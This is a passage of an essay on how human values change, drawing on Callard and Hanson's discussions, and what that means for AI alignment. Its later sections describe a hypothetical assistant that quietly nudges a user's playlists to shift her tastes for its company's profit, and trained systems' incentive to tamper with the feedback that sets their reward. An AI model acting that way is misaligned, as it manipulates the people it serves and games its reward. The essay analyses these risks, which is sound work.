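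The two approaches also differ in practice. A student who puts the chance at 0.3 can't expect the evidence to raise it to 0.8, because the probabilities the student might end up with have to average 0.3. The chance of reaching 0.8 is therefore at most three in eight. The sensible policy is to try some music and stop if the probability falls below one in six, where studying is no longer worth it. An aspirant may take early boredom as a sign that she hasn't learned to listen yet, and try harder. Her persistence makes her more likely to reach the pleasures that take years, but also more likely to waste those years. Callard acknowledges this danger, and mentioned people who are so determined to love someone that they put effort into it and get nowhere, but she gives no rule for when to stop.

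A decision theorist could reply that practice may cause people to love music, and include that possibility in the sum. The theory could then recommend practice, but only after someone decided whether an evening of Schubert counts as 1 or 10.

Callard's own aspiration is for people to be able to talk through everything in their lives without shying away, which would take a "conceptual literacy" as widespread as reading. Hanson suggested an easier alternative, in which a community of intellectuals could study people's average motives and report them to everyone else. Someone who can't bear to know their own height could similarly learn that most people are between four and seven feet tall. Callard compared this to wanting to appreciate modern art and instead counting the visitors outside the museum. An easier substitute may satisfy someone who wants to love music only to impress people, but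 not someone who wants to love music for itself.

Callard's test is a useful way to tell an intrinsic value from a means. Hanson said he might want to lose habits that hinder his intellectual work, such as being too proud. He compared this to switching his taste from chocolate to strawberry if academics disliked people who like chocolate. By Callard's test, this is self-cultivation, since any other way of helping his work would do as well. She warned him that such flaws can look tiny until one starts to work on them.

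### Doubt, appreciation and other methods

Callard and Hanson returned to the subject in February 2026, in the Minds Almost Meeting episode *Can We Change Values?* Hanson began by saying that people fill their heads quickly and carelessly with whatever they get from parents or films, and should therefore be ready to revise all of it, including their values.

Callard replied that doubt is the wrong tool for values. In her view, valuing something means being disposed to believe it is valuable, to want to engage with it, and to have feelings about it, such as grief at losing it. She believes square dancing is valuable but has no interest in doing it, so she doesn't value it in this sense. Doubting something means asking whether it is true, and of these, only the belief can be true or false. We can criticise one value in light of another, as when she asks whether her love of buying dresses leaves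 any space in her bedroom, but that doesn't tell her whether to care more about the dresses or the space.

Hanson answered that people can question beliefs only by relying on other beliefs, yet still manage to improve them. This is a good reply, and Callard accepted that people can adjust some values in light of others. But she had in mind a more radical change, in which our values come closer to what is really valuable. She argued that we make this change by adding to our values, not by discarding bad ones as we do with beliefs we doubt. In her view, we come to appreciate something more fully, and other values may then become less prominent.

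Hanson thought that both processes just adjust weights, some up and some down. He had once wanted the usual markers of status, but then he met people who had them and saw that they benefited less than he had hoped, while other kinds of success came to seem more attractive. Callard described this change as gaining a value. In her account, he learned that what mattered was having insights, and he now wants status only for those. Her account fits her own example better than his. She used to collect books, and stopped caring about them when she realised that she loved the ideas in them. Hanson's disappointment with status could have put him off it without anything replacing it. Callard agreed that people can simply stop caring about things, but said we have more direct control over coming to care.

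Hanson objected that there are hundreds of ways to change one's values, and that Callard was declaring only one of them proper. Callard answered that many things can change our values without our doing the changing. A pill might remove a belief, but that isn't like thinking the question through. Hanson said he would happily use any method that worked. But a pill installs whatever value you choose, good or bad, so it can't correct a mistake in the choice. Callard is right that this makes it different from learning.

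That objection doesn't cover everything on Hanson's list, though. One of his methods is to trace a value's consequences and see whether they are repellent or glorious. Callard said that we all already do this as much as we think we should. Hanson has the stronger argument here, because someone who visits a slaughterhouse to find out whether they still want to eat meat is doing something deliberate, and may come back with different values.

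He also suggested comparing your choices across many similar cases and revising those that don't fit together. Callard called this shallow because, when two values conflict, you will keep whichever you care about more. She is right that coherence alone can't determine which value to give up.

Hanson's remaining suggestion was to spend time with people whose values differ from yours. "We tend to hate such people," Callard said, and she counted the influence of the people around us as something that happens to us. This seems to conflict with her own book, where she writes, in a passage that Marshall's interview reproduces, that aspirants find mentors to emulate and fellow travellers to compete with. If choosing a mentor is part of aspiring, choosing one's company can be too.

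Callard was more persuasive when she described how she reads. Someone looking for their keys knows what keys look like and stops looking once they see them. When she reads the French thinker Michel Foucault, she doesn't assume she already knows what a good idea looks like, because the book may teach her that. When we trace a value's consequences or check it for coherence, we judge it by standards we already have, but in this kind of search the standard can change along the way.

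### Hanson's own change of values

Hanson offered his own politics as an example. He has become much less libertarian in the last few years, mainly through studying cultural evolution. He came to think that many familiar packages of values may die out because they aren't adaptive enough, and this made him care more about adaptiveness. He then noticed that the adaptive cultures of the past weren't very libertarian, and took this as a warning. The warning is weak because hardly any past cultures were very libertarian, including those that failed.

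Callard asked Hanson whether he had come to value adaptiveness more, or had always valued both highly and not seen the conflict. Hanson said he had assumed they were compatible, so he had never had to rank them. He compared this to water, which people value enormously but hardly think about until it runs short.

Hanson's answer doesn't fit neatly into either of their theories. In standard decision theory, a person's preferences already determine how much liberty they would give up for how much adaptiveness, so Hanson would only have learned that he had to make the trade. But by his own account, he had no ranking of the two until the conflict forced him to form one. If so, he settled a question that his values had left open, rather than uncovering a hidden preference, as with the mushrooms, or working towards a value he had only glimpsed, as Jane does. Many changes of mind in middle age may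 also settle questions of this kind.

At the end of the episode, Hanson said that standard decision theory assumes your values don't change, but "yes, they do", so he has to think about how to manage the change. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he has been more reluctant to give up the theory. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, he accepts the standard framework and concludes that the "values" people change must be subgoals that serve deeper, constant ones. The only deeper value he suggests is the wish for our associates' respect, and he suspects that few people would embrace it. In *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, however, he writes that humans often change even their basic values.

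A commenter under that post, who had specialised in decision theory at graduate school, objected that the theory allows a person's values to change between decisions, as long as they apply the same values to all the outcomes of any one decision. If so, Hanson can admit that values change and still use the theory for most of what economists study. It still doesn't cover decisions like Jane's, where the choice itself will change the values she would use to judge it.

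## Which values AI alignment should preserve

### Taking humanity for granted

In the last minutes of the Minds Almost Meeting episode *Can We Change Values?*, Hanson mentioned people who prize distinctively human ways of living and are repulsed by the thought of AIs that lack them. Callard said she wasn't repulsed. Hanson had just admitted that he never ranked adaptiveness against liberty because he assumed the two went together, and Callard suggested that the worried might think people untroubled by AI, like her and Hanson, make a similar assumption about humanity. On this view, the untroubled value humanity as everyone does, but they don't expect anything to threaten it, so they have never asked what they would give up to keep it. Callard didn't say whether she thought this was right.

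Hanson compared the worried to political conservatives. Someone who has loved a certain America all their life sees the young treating it carelessly, but the young grew up in a different America and may not be attached to the old one. Callard thought her model gave the two sides a way to talk. If people can come to care more about something they already care about a little, the worried can try to show the others what they are missing. Demanding consistency can't do this, because someone can care only a little about humanity and still be consistent.

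Callard's suggestion is about how people might persuade each other, not how to design an AI. Either side could use it, since an enthusiast could invite worried people to care more about new kinds of mind. It also takes time and a willing listener, and developers have to train their next model before the argument is over.

### A song, a genre or something like music

Anyone who wants to preserve humanity has to say what would count as preserving it. Hanson pressed this point on Katja Grace in their 2023 conversation, which Lantz paraphrases. Someone who loves a particular song might accept its disappearance as long as people still liked hip hop. They might accept the end of hip hop if people still had music, and even the end of music if people still enjoyed something like it that was difficult and left room for skill and expression. Hanson was bothered that he could find no principle for deciding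 where to stop.

If alignment preserved the most specific values, it would force one generation's musical tastes on everyone who came later. Callard's point that nobody foresees the gains from change counts heavily against that. But more abstract values are described so loosely that a contest between trading programs might satisfy the description.

Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. That is true, but it doesn't tell them how specific or general those values are. Her example of food is more useful. She enjoys broccoli and wouldn't mind coming to enjoy other foods instead, but she would mind if she stopped liking what she ate. People can likewise ask themselves whether they would feel a loss if something else replaced music. A composer and a casual listener will probably answer differently, so the method won't produce one list of values for everybody.

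Hanson doubted that people have answers to find about which values to preserve. Economists infer what people value from their choices, but this gives precise results only for options close to the ones those people have faced. Someone's choice between two records provides very little evidence about whether minds in the distant future should have music. Hanson himself had no strong feelings about such remote cases.

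This is a good reason not to build a detailed answer into a machine, but people can recognise some losses without a complete theory of what they value. Grace imagined a world in which nothing happened except a number growing in a ledger. She was fairly sure it would lack whatever she cared about, though she couldn't say exactly what that was.

She seemed to care most that somebody should experience and enjoy the future. Hanson thought the market might achieve this cheaply. If customers wanted assistants with real experiences, they might pay at least 5 percent more for them, and the easiest way to make a machine seem to have experiences might be to give it some. Grace suspected that many people would rather have a cook or chauffeur without any. Hanson's own view that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness raises another problem for his proposal. Customers couldn't check whether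 an assistant had real experiences, so a seller could charge the extra 5 percent for a good imitation.

### If human values would drift anyway

Hanson told Grace that his main fear is a civilization so afraid of change that it never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. He would rather have very strange descendants who fill the nearest million galaxies. When Grace suggested delaying to gain more control over future values, he doubted it would make much difference in the long run. He also thought such control was unfair and pointed out that the computer makers of 1960 didn't try to decide what all later computers would be like. Grace replied that those makers did build the computers they wanted at the time. Her reply fits alignment well, since developers can choose the values of the system they are building now and leave decisions about later systems to later people.

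The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has answered the wider argument behind this. Hanson, who counts AIs as descendants, holds that human values would become alien to us even without AI, so it is arbitrary to fear the values of AIs so much more. Carlsmith accepts the forecast for the sake of argument, and even supposes that our human descendants would eventually care about nothing better than making paperclips. He argues that anyone who wants the future to contain something of value would then have two problems, AI and the drift in human values. The prospect of losing everything through human drift is no reason to welcome the same loss from AI, and if anything it is a reason to try to influence human drift as well.

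Hanson often asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature will be glad of the process that gave it its values, even one whose only aim is to cause suffering. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks, if they could think it through, would be glad that they didn't make us more like themselves. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery, but if a good argument would have changed his mind, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

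Hanson can't easily use this defence of change. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, he told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that arguments do little to change values, and that people mostly go along as the world changes around them. Mowshowitz thought that most people from the past would, on reflection, come to endorse most of our attitudes. If Mowshowitz is right, history gives us some reason to trust later generations. It gives us much less on Hanson's account, because the changes would have happened whether or not there were good reasons for them.

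Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort with one generation deciding for the rest, and he doesn't conclude that we should fix the future's values in detail. He wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse if we understood it. He denies that choosing which minds to create amounts to brainwashing, because before they exist there is nobody to brainwash. But he concedes that the worry is more serious for present AI training, which doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch.

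### Legitimate and illegitimate change

If the aim is to leave room for good changes, developers need a way to tell them from bad ones. The researcher Nora Ammann judges a change by how it comes about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She assesses legitimacy by how much the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it.

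Ammann draws on Callard's account of aspiration. In one of her examples, a man is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he listens closely for weeks until he loves it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that reveres it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same taste, but only the man's change is legitimate. A third person discovers jazz because a recommendation system keeps serving videos about it, and Ammann thinks this case has features of the other two.

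The test lets people judge a change without first agreeing on whether jazz, or music, has to survive. But it detects manipulation better than honest mistakes, because someone can come to love a bad cause slowly, freely and with every chance to turn back. It is also hard to apply to children. A six-year-old whose parents send her to piano lessons directs very little of the change that follows, yet few people would call that change illegitimate.

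### Two music assistants

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to help her learn to love classical music. She now values an evening of Schubert at 1 and an evening of bland background music at 2. One assistant, the teacher, suggests what to listen for, sends her to concerts and asks what she heard. After two years, she values Schubert at 10. Another assistant, made by a company that earns more from background music, adjusts her playlists a little every day. Within a month, she values background music at 10.

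If the developers tell an assistant to satisfy her current tastes, it will play background music, because 2 is more than 1, and never teach her anything. If they tell it to satisfy whatever tastes she has at the time, its best option is to adjust the playlists, which gets her to 10 almost two years sooner. Neither instruction leads to the teacher. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines this difficulty in general. Developers often train a system by rewarding it for good results, which can give it an incentive to tamper with the feedback that determines its reward. Removing every incentive to influence people would prevent that, but it would also rule out the teacher.

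The teacher is better because the woman asked for this change, can see how the assistant is helping and can stop at any time. She can also check what she has learned on her own, by talking to other listeners or by noticing things in a quartet that the assistant never mentioned. The playlist scheme would probably fail if someone explained it to her.

The user's request doesn't settle everything, because she may change her mind halfway. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) applies Callard's theory to this problem. He imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and recommends steps from the first towards the second. A lapsed vegetarian asks it whether to eat the meat her host has cooked. The adviser reminds her of her ideal, and she says it isn't her ideal. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start,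 she may really have changed, or she may be making excuses. The adviser will obstruct real changes if it always holds her to her old goal, but it will help her give up whenever the goal becomes hard if it always accepts what she says.

Lang wants the adviser and the user to reason about this together. The adviser should ask what has changed and point out where the user's words and past behaviour conflict. It should expect a fuller explanation when a change is sudden, large and hard to account for. It should normally side with the values she has endorsed after deliberation. Lang's exception is Huckleberry Finn, who believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery but does so anyway. An adviser that sided with Huck's considered values would have told him to turn Jim in.

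This proposal is weak because Callard's aspirants can't fully explain themselves. A music student who listens for something she can't yet hear would do badly under questioning, while a fluent person with a poor excuse might do well. Lang reduces the problem by asking users to justify only the claim that their values have changed, not the new values themselves. He also accepts that the adviser may influence the answer. If the user thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself, its picture of who she wants to be may come true because she believed it. He follows Callard's principle that a mentor cannot "implant a love of music", so the adviser can offer help but the user has to do the work.

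### How much influence to allow

Chatbots already influence what people value. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a chatbot conversation of ten minutes or less moved people's reported priorities towards a personal focus. They shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points more on the rating scale than a comparison group given non-interactive AI material, a difference of about a third to a half of a standard deviation. The shift was temporary, and the extra time the chatbot group had to reflect may explain part of it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports more durable effects. The researchers tried to make some people's moral judgments stricter and other people's more lenient, and measured three times how immoral participants rated various acts and how much punishment they favoured.

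The same paper cites an earlier finding that biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. That is a problem for any test that relies on the user knowing what the system is doing, since the woman with the playlists might read a full disclosure and still be influenced.

Complaints won't reveal all such cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, gives guidelines for spotting conversations in which an AI has distorted someone's value judgments. One sign is that the user later says the values they adopted "didn't sit right" and blames the AI. Under the guidelines, reviewers must not infer regret that the user hasn't clearly expressed. This prevents false alarms, but a user who is delighted with her new taste for background music won't report any regret.

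Another approach is to limit the amount of change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures the gap between how a person's preferences develop under a given system and how they would have developed under a baseline. It limits both the total gap over a period and the gap at each step. In the music example, assume that the woman's tastes would have stayed the same without any assistant. The teacher moves her by 9 points and the playlists by only 8, so a limit on the total would treat the teacher as worse. A limit on speed works better, because the teacher moves her by less than 0.4 points a month and the playlists move her by 8 points in one month. But a company could pass that limit too if its playlists made the same change over two years.

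Strict limits carry the opposite risk of holding people to the tastes they started with. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that a system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to a user's future selves. In its model, stronger anchoring to the past made the population worse off. The paper suggests updating the system's picture of the user quickly. This would help the teacher keep up with a student who is learning, but it would also lead the playlist assistant to treat the taste it had just produced as the user's own.

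Developers need to know why a preference changed, as *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues. An AI should give people's later judgments more weight if they changed because people thought more about the case, but it should treat mere day-to-day variation as noise. An assistant's influence may also have caused the change, and its logs might show this more clearly than anything the user could report.

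### Keeping the power to correct mistakes

Two companies have published different ways of handling values that may be mistaken. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains why a model should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other ethical aims, because its training may have given it flawed values. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, starts from faithfulness to human intent. A model should serve what people value, within OpenAI's limits and under human oversight, and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. Faithfulness to instructions alone wouldn't protect the woman with the playlists, because she would now be asking for background music. However, the Model Spec also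 includes human agency among its basic values.

Both documents depend on people keeping enough power to correct AI systems. Callard and Hanson recorded an episode called *AI Risk* in 2023 with the AI researcher David Duvenaud, who has since argued that people could lose that power even if developers solve alignment. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud compared humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads. People whose work nobody needs could likewise have assistants that respect their values perfectly but very little say over the rest of the economy.
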